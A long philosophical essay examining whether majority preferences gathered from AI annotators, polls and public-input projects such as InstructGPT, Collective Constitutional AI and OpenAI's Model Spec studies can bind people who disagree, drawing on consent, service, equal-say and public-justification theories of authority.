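Even if Wolff is right, people can have reasons to do as others say. On a sinking ship, a passenger may follow the captain's orders because disobedience would cause confusion. He isn't obeying in Wolff's sense, since he would do the same if everyone were following another passenger's orders. Similarly, the dissenter might give callers answer A to avoid disrupting the advice service. That would be her own decision, and it would not show that the vote had any authority.

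Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism*, the source of this argument, considers whether democracy is an exception. People who voted for a law can remain autonomous when they follow it, because they willed it themselves. Someone who voted against it has thought about a moral question and rejected an option, which a superior power then forces on him. On this view, A could bind the sixty but not the forty.

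Premise 2 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Wolff himself says that a patient who lets a doctor decide his treatment gives up his autonomy in that matter, and that this can be reasonable. If the duty to judge for oneself can give way to health, it might also give way to a promise or to fairness. Authority would then be possible, but its defenders would need to say what justifies it in this case.

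### Consent

A promise is the most obvious possible ground for binding a dissenter. Locke uses one in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) to explain why majorities bind people who voted against them.

1. People are naturally free, so only their own consent can put them under anyone's political power.
2. People who form a political society agree to act together as one body.
3. One body can move only one way, and it has to go where the greater force carries it, which is the will of the majority.
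4. So everyone who joins has agreed to accept the majority's decisions, including those she opposes.

Locke adds that a person who accepted only the decisions she agreed with would be as free as before she joined, so her agreement to join would mean nothing. He also argues that a society that required unanimity would not last, because illness and business keep some people away and those who attend disagree. He allows people to agree on a higher threshold than a bare majority.

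Wolff replies that premise 3 is false if "force" means power, since minorities often dominate. If it means moral weight, Locke has not explained why the minority should give way. He grants that a promise to obey the majority would create an obligation, although he calls it "voluntary slavery". But people could just as well promise to obey a minority, or a dictator chosen each day by lot. A promise to accept whatever the hundred preferred would bind the dissenter, but so would a promise to accept whatever the developer's chief executive preferred.

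Few people have made such a promise, so Locke relies on tacit consent. He holds that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads consents to obey its laws for as long as she does so. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, objects that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to emigrate. Hume says we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the ocean.

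Hume also thinks that an appeal to promises explains very little. He argues that people must keep their promises because society could not function otherwise, and that this is also a reason to obey a government, whether or not anyone promised to. He still calls consent the best foundation for government where it exists, but thinks it has rarely existed.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, accepts that silence can be genuine consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence this way:

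1. People know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it.
3. They know when that time ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman asked objectors to identify themselves by cutting off an arm, silence would not be consent. Simmons thinks that continued residence in a country may never satisfy the fifth condition, even if the state offered everyone a formal choice and helped the poor to leave, because people cannot take their friends and family with them.

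Simmons also distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. A person can approve of a government without having agreed to obey it, and can be bound by an agreement she has come to hate. A survey finding that 90 per cent of users were happy with the assistant would show that they approve of it, but not that any of them had agreed to be bound by anything.

### Whether accepting terms of use is consent to a standard

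A developer might say that users consent when they accept its terms. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, gives an example that supports this. A sign outside a port terminal in Barbados said that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to a search. Puryear went in to reach the city and did not aim to consent, but he had read the sign and entered freely, so he concludes that he consented. He also thinks a person can consent without knowing it, provided she could reasonably be expected to know.

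Suppose the assistant's terms state that its answers follow a panel's preferences. A private user who reads this and keeps using the assistant, although she could easily switch to another, has consented to receive such answers. She has not agreed that they are right or promised to repeat them to anyone. The terms could bind her to a standard only if they required her to act on it, as in "Advisers must give callers the assistant's answer."

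Many users never read the terms. Edward adapts Simmons's boardroom example by imagining a member who has stopped listening. The chairman may take his silence for agreement, but in his own mind the member has agreed to nothing. Puryear would ask whether the member should have been listening. It is reasonable to expect people to read a one-line sign, but much less reasonable to expect them to find one clause in forty pages.

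The developer would find it harder to show that the dissenter consented, because the advice service, rather than the dissenter, probably accepted the terms. Even if she had to click "I accept" before starting work, that may not count as consent, since Simmons says that silence is not consent when people can object only by resigning and losing their company benefits. Her employer would have a better case if it had told her about the rule before she took the job and she had other offers. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. If so, a written objection to her manager would be strong evidence that she had not consented.

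Estlund, in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, questions whether people can always escape authority by refusing consent. Consent under duress is void, and he argues that a refusal can also be void if it is wrong to refuse. Suppose that after a plane crash, a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured tells a passenger to do as she says. The passenger can't excuse himself by saying that he never agreed to take orders from her. Nicolas Frank objects that this theory combines the weaknesses of consent and natural duty as well as their strengths. Even if the theory survives this objection, the defender would have to show that it is wrong for the dissenter to refuse the vote's authority. Refusing is clearly wrong after a crash, when people may die unless somebody takes charge, but the stakes are far lower when a vote decides whether callers hear A or B.

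### Service

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are justified by how well they help people act on reasons they already have.

1. A directive can bind a person only if she would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by not doing so. This is the normal justification thesis, as *The Service Conception* states it.
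2. The matter must also be one on which it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. This is the independence condition.
3. If a directive meets both conditions, the person has a duty to follow it.
4. The directive then replaces some of her own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh against them. This is the pre-emption thesis.

An authority of this kind may bind one person and not another. Suppose the assistant also uses the combined judgements of many people to tell staff whether a caller needs a doctor urgently, and later checks show it was right in 80 of every 100 calls. A new adviser relying on her own judgement is right in 60, while the dissenter, after years of experience, is right in 90. The new adviser should follow the assistant and the dissenter should not, although they have the same employer and use the same system.

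Suppose the new adviser overrules the assistant in the 25 calls where she disagrees with it most strongly, and she is right in 10 of them. The assistant was right in the other 15, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 75. She would do better not to act on her own view of these calls, which is why Raz thinks the directive should replace her reasons.

Gur sets this account against Wolff's argument in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (2024). Raz's followers can say that the new adviser still uses her judgement, because she decides whom to follow. Wolff could reply that she is not really obeying, just as the passenger was not really obeying the captain. They would still disagree about whether she should judge each call afresh, and on that question the figures support Raz's view.

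The argument is harder to apply to assisted dying, because no later check can show which verdict was right. The independence condition may also fail. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a matchmaker would choose better, and an adviser may have a similar reason to decide for herself before telling a distressed person, in her own voice, whether it is wrong to help someone die. She has less reason to do so if she is only passing on the service's official position.

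In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund raises a more general objection, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If a neighbour understands money better than the dissenter, she has a reason to take his advice, but no duty to hand over her salary when he tells her to. Himma makes the same complaint in the title of a paper, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*. *The Service Conception* notes that a duty to obey an authority's command is in some sense *owed* to the authority. If the new adviser ignores the assistant and mishandles a call, she may wrong the caller, but she hardly wrongs the people whose judgements trained the assistant.

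Raz can reply that a person who knows she would act better by following someone has all the reason she needs to follow them. This is convincing about medicines and road safety, but less so about politics. In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. One reason to agree is that people could complain that a competent military government had no right to rule them, even if it made better laws than an elected parliament. In a master's thesis, Coke (2018) also worries that people may be justified in obeying selectively, depending on the reasons each of them has. Raz accepts this consequence because he denies that there is a general obligation to obey the law.

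An aggregate of preferences can meet Raz's conditions even if nobody voted, because all that matters is how well following it helps people do what they have reason to do. But the hundred said which answer they preferred, and their preferences help the dissenter only if they are a good guide to what she already has reason to do for callers. The one exception is when callers who ring twice ought to get the same answer. The staff then have a reason to follow *some* common rule, and either the vote or a coin toss could supply one.

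### Equal say

Some defenders of democracy answer Estlund's question by saying that after a fair vote nobody is boss. The losers follow a decision over which they had as much power as anyone else. The argument has several versions, but its general form is this:

1. The members of a group need a common decision and disagree about what it should be.
2. Each member has an equal claim to influence it.
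3. A majority vote gives them equal influence.
4. A loser who disregards the result gives her own judgement more weight than everyone else's.
5. So she has a reason to comply, even if the majority is wrong.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that majority rule respects people's opinions. Majority rule does not require anyone to pretend to agree, and it gives each opinion as much weight as it can have without counting more than another. Thomas Christiano notes that people's judgements tend to favour their own interests, so nobody can safely let others decide what is good for her. He argues that equal votes treat people as equals in a way that everyone can *see*, and that a person who ignores the result treats the others as inferiors. By the same reasoning, a majority loses its authority if it takes away some people's votes or basic liberties.

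Niko Kolodny argues that being subject to another person's superior power is objectionable even if she uses it well, because it makes one her inferior. An equal opportunity to influence decisions prevents this. Daniel Viehoff compares citizens to friends who regard each other as equals. If two friends always go where the richer one wants because she is paying, her money has an influence that it should not have between friends. A fair procedure lets them act together without either one's greater power determining what they do, but only if they follow the result.

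Estlund objects that fairness alone cannot explain why people should vote. Tossing a coin between A and B would give both sides an equal chance. Wolff considers drawing a ballot from a basket, which in this case would give B a 40 per cent chance instead of the zero it has under majority rule. Yet hardly anyone would want to make laws by coin toss or lottery. Estlund concludes that a procedure has authority partly because it tends to produce good decisions. It must do better than chance, and people must be able to see this from any reasonable point of view. He does not require the best procedure, which might be rule by experts, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

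Supporters of equal say can correctly reply that a vote, unlike a coin flip, responds to people's opinions. But responding to opinions is a good way to make decisions only if the opinions have some value, which is close to Estlund's point. A defender could accept both requirements and argue that the vote was fair and more reliable than chance. Neither claim depends on the jury theorem's conclusion that large majorities are almost always right.

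The dissenter was one of the hundred, and the developer counted her preference once, like everyone else's. However, premise 1 is doubtful because the hundred had nothing to decide together. They were strangers at separate screens, without the kind of relationship Viehoff wants to protect. Kolodny's argument also depends on how much power people face. Steingrüber and Baum apply his term "tempering factors" to background conditions such as whether users can easily switch to another assistant. A user who can easily switch has less need for an equal say in what this assistant tells her.

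Premise 4 is also doubtful. If the other ninety-nine only said which answer they liked, they were not trying to settle what the dissenter should say, so she does not put herself above them by giving callers B.

### Answering a poll and taking part in a decision

A poll measures what people think, whereas a vote lets them decide something, and this affects what the organisers may do with the answers. A pollster who loses ten responses at random gets a slightly less accurate estimate and can fix that by asking ten more people. If an election official throws away ten ballots, ten people lose their say, and recruiting ten other voters would not make up for it. A pollster may also count one young man's answer twice because too few young men replied, which would be fraud in an election.

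The developer's comparison resembles a vote in that a hundred people chose between two options and the developer counted their choices, but it lacks four things that help explain why the losers of a vote should accept the result.

People who take part in a decision have advance notice that they are making one and know whom it will govern, so they can look for information and try to persuade one another. If the developer asked only "Which answer do you prefer?", the dissenter may have spent ten seconds answering. She might have argued for B if she had known that the result would determine what she told callers.

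The hundred people the developer happened to recruit had equal votes, but most of the advice service's staff and callers, who have to live with the result, had none. The vote was therefore not an equal one among the people it governs.

Voters need to know what will follow from each result. A person may like to read a firm verdict herself and still think it wrong to give one to every caller. If the developer asked people what they liked to read and used the answers to decide what every caller gets, it did not let her make that decision either.

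The losers of an election can contest the result by criticising it and checking the count, and they can try to reverse it at the next election. The dissenter cannot reopen the preference comparison and may never learn that it took place.

Wolff once proposed, "a good deal more than half in earnest", that the United States attach a voting machine to every television. The machines would have collected preferences as today's systems do. But the scheme would have been more than a very large poll, because Wolff also wanted a debate on every channel each evening, briefings on technical questions, a "Public Dissenter" to make sure people heard unusual views, and a vote each Friday.

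Suppose the advice service followed his example. Two weeks before a vote, it sends both answers to its forty advisers, explains that the result will govern what they tell callers, and invites them to suggest other answers. After a discussion, they vote 24 to 16 for A, the same 60 to 40 split as before, and agree to review the decision in six months. The dissenter loses again, but this time she has a much stronger reason to comply, because her colleagues decided with her about their common work, and if she ignored the decision she would be claiming an exemption that none of them has. The callers still had no vote, so the decision does not bind them to agree with what they hear.

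Real elections often fall short of these conditions too. Simmons says the average voter may have only a minimal awareness of taking part. Wolff points out that if an election concerns four issues, with three, four, two and three possible positions, there are 72 combinations of views and only a handful of candidates. Comparisons of AI answers also combine several issues in one choice, since two answers may differ in length and tone as well as in whether they give a verdict. An election's defects matter less if people can correct its results at the next one, though groups that lose every time may have a separate complaint.

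Even if Coyne is right that annotators can have authority over a company that agrees to accept their results, it is harder to see how they could exercise authority over someone else without knowing it. The advice service's staff could vote to adopt the result of the developer's poll, but then their own vote would bind the dissenter.

### Public justification

A fair vote can still impose something that the losers have no reason of their own to accept. Theories of public justification try to rule this out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

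1. People are free and equal, so nobody may impose a rule on others just because she believes it is right.
2. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life.
3. So a rule is justified only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason to accept it.
4. This rule passes that test.
5. So it has authority even over a reasonable person who would have preferred a different one.

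In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls applied a test of this kind to the basic terms of a constitution. People should justify those terms with reasons that others can be expected to share, not with the teachings of one religion or philosophy. Citizens may then have to accept ordinary laws they voted against, because they have reason to accept the system that produced those laws. Rawls was concerned with political power, and extending his test to a company's product requires a further argument.

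Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), does not require people to share their reasons. One person may accept a rule because of her faith and another because it is efficient. But each must have reason to prefer it to having no common rule at all. Suppose three of the service's advisers rank the options like this:

| Adviser | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter of A | Always give A | Let each adviser choose | Always give B | No common rule |
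| The dissenter | Always give B | Let each adviser choose | Always give A | No common rule |
| A religious colleague | Always give B | Let each adviser choose | No common rule | Always give A |

Here "let each adviser choose" means that the service offers both approved answers, and "no common rule" means that advisers say whatever they like. The dissenter likes "always give A" least of the three rules, but she prefers it to no common rule, so she has a reason to accept it. Her religious colleague prefers no common rule to "always give A", so that rule fails the test however many people vote for it. The other two rules pass. Gaus thinks that reasoning alone may not select one rule from those that pass, and that people can settle on one through their social practices.

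Whether A fails depends on whether the religious colleague counts as reasonable. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them if others do. They also accept that honest and intelligent people can disagree because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. The colleague may well meet these conditions. Gaus asks whether people have reasoned adequately from their own values and beliefs, a test that even more people would probably pass.

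Very few rules pass if the definition is wide. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people affected by an AI system would agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too little to regulate the system. All hundred voters might agree that the assistant should state the law correctly and not mock callers, but that would not settle whether it should give A or B. A narrower definition lets more rules pass, but only because it leaves out some of the people who object. If a developer called everyone who rejected A unreasonable, that would not show that A was justified.

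Steingrüber and Baum also point out that some people may reasonably reject the rules of a democratic procedure itself, such as the rule that votes must be free and equal. Estlund raises a similar problem about the test of reasonable acceptance. The test should itself be acceptable to everyone it counts as reasonable, but a sect could satisfy this by counting only its own members as reasonable. Estlund concludes that defenders of the test must claim it is true that they have identified the right group. They therefore rely on at least one moral claim that some people reject, and cannot use the test to avoid taking sides altogether. This does not make the test useless, since every other ground also relies on some moral claim.

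A count of preferences is poor evidence of public justification, because a forced choice doesn't show what the forty could accept. The developer would have to ask them that, and why they reject the other answers. If all forty said they could accept A as long as the assistant also mentioned the case against it, the developer would have good reason to offer that. The developer would still be relying on the reasons people gave, and one person with a sound objection would matter more than a large majority.

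### What each ground requires

The grounds can be combined. For example, the dissenter might have agreed to accept staff votes, and those votes might also have been fair. A defender who relies on only one ground has to meet all of its requirements.

| Ground | What must be true for it to bind the dissenter | What the developer's comparison lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She knew what she was agreeing to, could refuse without great cost, and agreed to follow the result as well as to use the product | Any agreement by her to follow the result |
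| Service | She would act better on her own reasons by following the result, and getting it right matters more here than deciding for herself | Evidence that the voters' preferences are a better guide than her own judgement |
| Equal say | A group that includes her needed a common decision and gave everyone it governs notice, an equal vote, knowledge of the stakes and a chance to reverse it | A common decision to make, notice, votes for others it governs, and a way to reopen it |
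| Fairness with reliability (Estlund) | The procedure was fair and does better than chance, and people can see this from any reasonable point of view | Fairness to those it governs, and evidence of reliability that both sides could accept |
| Public justification | Every reasonable person, including her, has sufficient reason to accept the rule or the procedure behind it | Information about what the forty could accept, and a defensible account of who is reasonable |

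## Whether the people who rate AI outputs speak for anyone else

The developer might try to repair its comparison by recruiting a representative sample and telling people what their choices will decide. Whether this gives the result authority over someone who disagrees depends on what the annotators are asked to do. An annotator hired to apply a company's policy does not represent the public, even if she applies it carefully.

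### What each role requires of annotators

According to Coyne, annotators can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of a wider population. Each of these jobs requires different people, instructions, checks and ways of combining the answers. Evidence has two rows in the table because evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views require different annotators.

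| Job | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Against the designers' own answers, or against one another | Usually by picking one answer and treating disagreement as noise |
| Give evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | Against one another | Usually by picking one answer |
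| Give evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | What the community would think | Not by whether they agree with one another or the designers | By keeping the proportions |
| Exercise authority | A random and representative sample | What the system should be allowed to do | Not by whether they agree with one another or the designers | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

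Suppose two annotators disagree. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, at least one of them has misread what the designers want, and the developer can correct her. If their job is to represent a divided public, both may be doing it correctly.

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Representatives have authority because they speak for the public independently of the designers' wishes. They lose that independence if the designers select them for agreeing, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they differ. Suppose the public is evenly split between A and B, and the developer favours A. The developer tests applicants on similar questions and marks them against its own answers. If 90 per cent of A's supporters pass but only 45 per cent of B's, two thirds of those who pass support A. The developer can then truthfully report a two-to-one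 majority for A among its annotators, but its own test produced that majority.

Extension can be combined with evidence when the designers want to follow the community's standards. Annotators who extend the designers' judgement should then report what the community thinks.

A developer can also give different questions to different people, as Coyne recommends. The company might decide the assistant's tone, since the product and the reputation are its own. People with medical knowledge might check doses, and a representative panel might decide whether the assistant takes sides in political controversies. When the results conflict, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Coyne accepts this and says we can ask whether that decision, too, should rest on extension, evidence or authority.

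It isn't always clear whether a project gives people authority. Coyne counts "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, as a clear example of one that does. The method models each annotator separately and lets whoever runs the system choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions. The researchers pointed out that no system for detecting offensive comments can please everyone, so somebody has to choose. But the person running the system makes that choice, and the "jurors" are predictions of how people would vote, so it seems doubtful that anyone has authority over that person.

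### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The company's researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They chose the contractors partly by how often their answers on a labelling task agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent, according to Coyne. The researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Their statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences was therefore accurate. They said they were not claiming that they, the contractors or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

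The instructions seem to have affected InstructGPT's answers. The model sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question with one fairly clear answer. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. If a developer gave a hundred people the same instruction and sixty chose the two-sided answer B, the count would partly measure how well they had followed the instruction.

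A defender could point out that a second group of contractors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, also greatly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. These results are good evidence that the contractors were not eccentric, but weak evidence about the wider public, because both sets of contractors came from the same suppliers and only occasional prompts touched on controversial subjects. The prompts also came from a narrow group of people, many of them OpenAI customers whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

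In the same year, Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. They largely let their crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit", as they put it in a passage Coyne quotes. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. Coyne therefore classifies these annotators as sources of evidence.

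Anthropic's annotators had more discretion than OpenAI's contractors, but that did not make them representatives of anyone else. A newspaper may let its restaurant critic decide what counts as good food without appointing her to speak for its readers. Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with the annotators in a Slack channel, which Coyne thinks diluted the annotators' judgements with the researchers' own.

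Loose instructions can also lead annotators to judge by different standards. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One person might have applied what she took to be company policy, another her own sense of harm, and a third what she thought most people would find harmful. Coyne calls this fragmentation, and suggests it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. When judgements made by such different standards are added together, the result is hard to describe as anyone's decision.

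### Attempts to gain a public mandate

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found so many inconsistent ratings, was an attempt to gather ratings from a wider range of people. Hannah Kirk and colleagues published it in 2024. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then talked to a range of language models and rated the answers. The researchers linked each rating to the participant who gave it, so that anyone using the data could see whose preferences they were using.

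PRISM surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries. That is an average of 20 per country, but most countries had far fewer because the researchers recruited larger samples from the United States and Britain to represent their populations. Nobody asked the participants to choose rules for an assistant, and no developer promised to follow the results. This is not a fault in PRISM, which was a survey for researchers, but a developer that trained a model on it could not claim that people in 75 countries had approved the product.

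Collective Constitutional AI was more like a vote, because the participants chose principles instead of answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the country's population. The participants used an online platform called Polis to write rules for an AI system and vote on one another's. The researchers removed irrelevant and repetitive rules, favoured those with support across different opinion groups, and turned the rest into a constitution. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The first model showed less social bias than the second and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

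Coyne suggests that a model trained like this extends the judgement of the representative body instead of the designers'. That may be true of the experimental model, but Anthropic still decided what its products would do. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but if a company can accept or decline a body's proposals one at a time, that body is only advisory. The preference for statements with wide support also makes the result less useful on divisive questions. If the participants had split over assisted dying along the usual lines, the constitution would probably not have mentioned it.

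OpenAI has used public input to revise the Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people as not yet reflecting broad perspectives. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a second study of about the same size. The participants lived in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably want different things, and explained the rankings. They did not review the Model Spec itself.

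1. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the researchers looked for cases where its rankings differed from people's.
2. A researcher or another AI model drafted changes to the Spec that would reduce the difference.
3. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, after considering safety policy and planned product changes as well as what the participants preferred.

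According to the LLMBase news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content as a result. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and concludes that they largely agree with the Spec. The company points out that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement. People can also like the answers a rule produces without accepting the rule or the company's right to make it. Agreement on particular subjects can also fall below the average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy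 theories, where a company would have most use for a public mandate.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not show the participants its final proposals, and that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. The participants judged each example separately, so they could say whether they liked a piece of erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety. This gives OpenAI a respectable reason not to do whatever they preferred, but it is also a reason to deny that they had decided anything.

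In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that the participants used to judge answers to 986 prompts. One version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict, and another keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. When a user asks whether universal basic income would help the American economy, the shorter list calls for thorough arguments on both sides, much like those in answer B. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter lists often reflect the participants' dominant views.

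The researchers then scored new answers against the criteria. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, but matched an individual's preference only a little over 60 per cent of the time. Even a fairly accurate summary of a group can be a poor guide to what one of its members wants. The researchers state that the criteria represent the people they surveyed, and do not claim to represent everyone's views.

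### Whose values OpenAI's rules follow in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains whose instructions its models should follow. The company's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. A few hard rules, mostly against contributing to serious harm or breaking the law, apply regardless of what businesses or users want. The rest are defaults that businesses and users can change, including the assistant's tone and point of view. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It writes that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

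Letting people change the defaults is a real concession to those who disagree with them. But it would not help the dissenter if the advice service that employs her had told the assistant to give verdicts, because the service's instructions would override hers.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several parts of the company approve the final text. OpenAI publishes the Spec and says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, but it does not describe any vote or veto for people outside the company. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law. The comparison fairly describes how general principles and worked examples fit together, but it is less apt as a claim about authority, because citizens or their representatives usually have some part in adopting and amending a constitution.

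OpenAI also favours "democratized access" to AI, but having access to AI is different from having a say in its rules. Everyone in a town can use its library without having helped make the library's rules.

### The projects as binding procedures

A vote binds the people who lose it only if they were told they were deciding something, had an equal vote with the others it governs, knew what would follow, and have a chance to reverse the result.

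| Project | Who took part | What they judged | What changed | Who kept the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, screened for agreement | Answers, under the researchers' instructions | The trained model | OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Crowdworkers, chosen for their conversations | Which answers were helpful or harmless | The trained model | Anthropic's researchers |
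| PRISM | About 1,500 people from 75 countries | Answers in their own conversations | A public dataset | Whoever uses the data |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | Proposed principles | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Answers that OpenAI had selected | Some of the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

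None of these projects meets all four requirements. Collective Constitutional AI comes closest, because its participants knew they were writing rules, could propose their own and had equal votes. If Anthropic had promised in advance to train its products on the result and to repeat the vote regularly, the participants would have had a good claim to authority *over Anthropic*. Users in other countries and Americans outside the sample would still have had no vote. They would need a reason to accept a randomly chosen body as speaking for them, as people do with juries.

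The two projects from 2022 did not try to do any of this, so they fail as votes only if somebody presents them as votes. Coyne calls that misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility for an assistant's harmful outputs appear to shift to the public while the company keeps control. The InstructGPT paper sets a good example here because it makes clear who is responsible.

### Whether an assistant's rules coerce its users

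A defender might give up the claim that the public's choice binds anyone, and argue instead that a democratic procedure would make the developer's power legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum examine this argument. A developer could justify imposing moral rules by showing that they were correct, but reasonable people disagree too deeply about morality for any developer to do this. Democratic approaches try to justify the rules politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say in them. The alternative, which Steingrüber and Baum call an epistocratic approach, leaves the rules to moral experts or theories. To show that democracy is preferable because it prevents illegitimate coercion, a defender has to establish four propositions.

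1. An AI system's rules can coerce the people who use it.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. An epistocratic approach cannot prevent it from being illegitimate.

Proposition 1 holds for the dissenter, who can't change assistants without leaving her job, but not for a private user who can easily switch. Even for the private user, switching helps only if the other assistants behave differently. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences vary substantially more than the answers of leading language models. So a user might try several companies' assistants and get much the same reply from each. Steingrüber and Baum themselves want safeguards against both monopolies and systems that are too uniformly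 aligned.

Proposition 2 assumes that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, although the argument began from uncertainty about what is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest the defender can reply that we are more certain of some moral claims than of others. This seems right, since a person can be sure that it is wrong to force people without good reason and still be unsure about assisted dying.

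A developer might also justify its choice without proof or a vote. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people who are morally uncertain should weight each moral view by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the developer assigns 60 per cent probability to views on which option A is better than option B by 1 unit, and 40 per cent to views on which A is worse by 3 units. The expected advantage of A is *(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6*, so the developer should choose B. If this rule is sound, it might justify the choice to people who took no part in it. But a dissenter can ask why the developer's probabilities should count instead of hers, and how the developer compared the stakes on one moral view with those on another.

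A problem with Proposition 3 is that some people may reasonably reject the procedure, and the rules everyone could accept may be too minimal to govern an assistant.

Proposition 4 is the weakest, because experts can avoid coercing people by leaving them a choice. Suppose the advice service let its staff choose between an assistant that gives A and one that gives B. The dissenter could no longer complain of coercion, even if a committee of philosophers had written both sets of rules. Competition between assistants can therefore prevent some of the coercion that defenders rely on voting to prevent. Competition works badly if only a few assistants are available, or if an employer or a government office chooses for everyone.

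Steingrüber and Baum conclude that perhaps neither approach is enough by itself, and favour combining expert judgement with public input and safeguards against monopoly. They also cite the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who argues that democratic justification legitimises coercion, not authority. If he is right, a defender who established all four propositions would have shown that a democratic developer may restrict the dissenter to answer A, but not that the result has authority over her.

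### The dispute over democratising AI

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued in 2025 that current proposals for democratic alignment, including crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF and constitutional AI, are not democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for getting a system to follow rules, and don't determine who should choose the rules. Either experts or the public could write a constitution or decide which judgements go into RLHF. They are right about the techniques, but Schuster and Kilov's complaint still applies to many of the projects that use them. OpenAI's researchers settled most of InstructGPT's rules themselves when they screened, instructed and advised the contractors. A developer's use of RLHF does not by itself show that the public chose anything.

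Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. In a later paper that Steingrüber and Baum quote, he and Geoff Keeling warned that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". That risk is a good reason to want a fair process, but the process need not be a vote. On assisted dying, letting each adviser choose between A and B might treat both sides more fairly than any majority decision.

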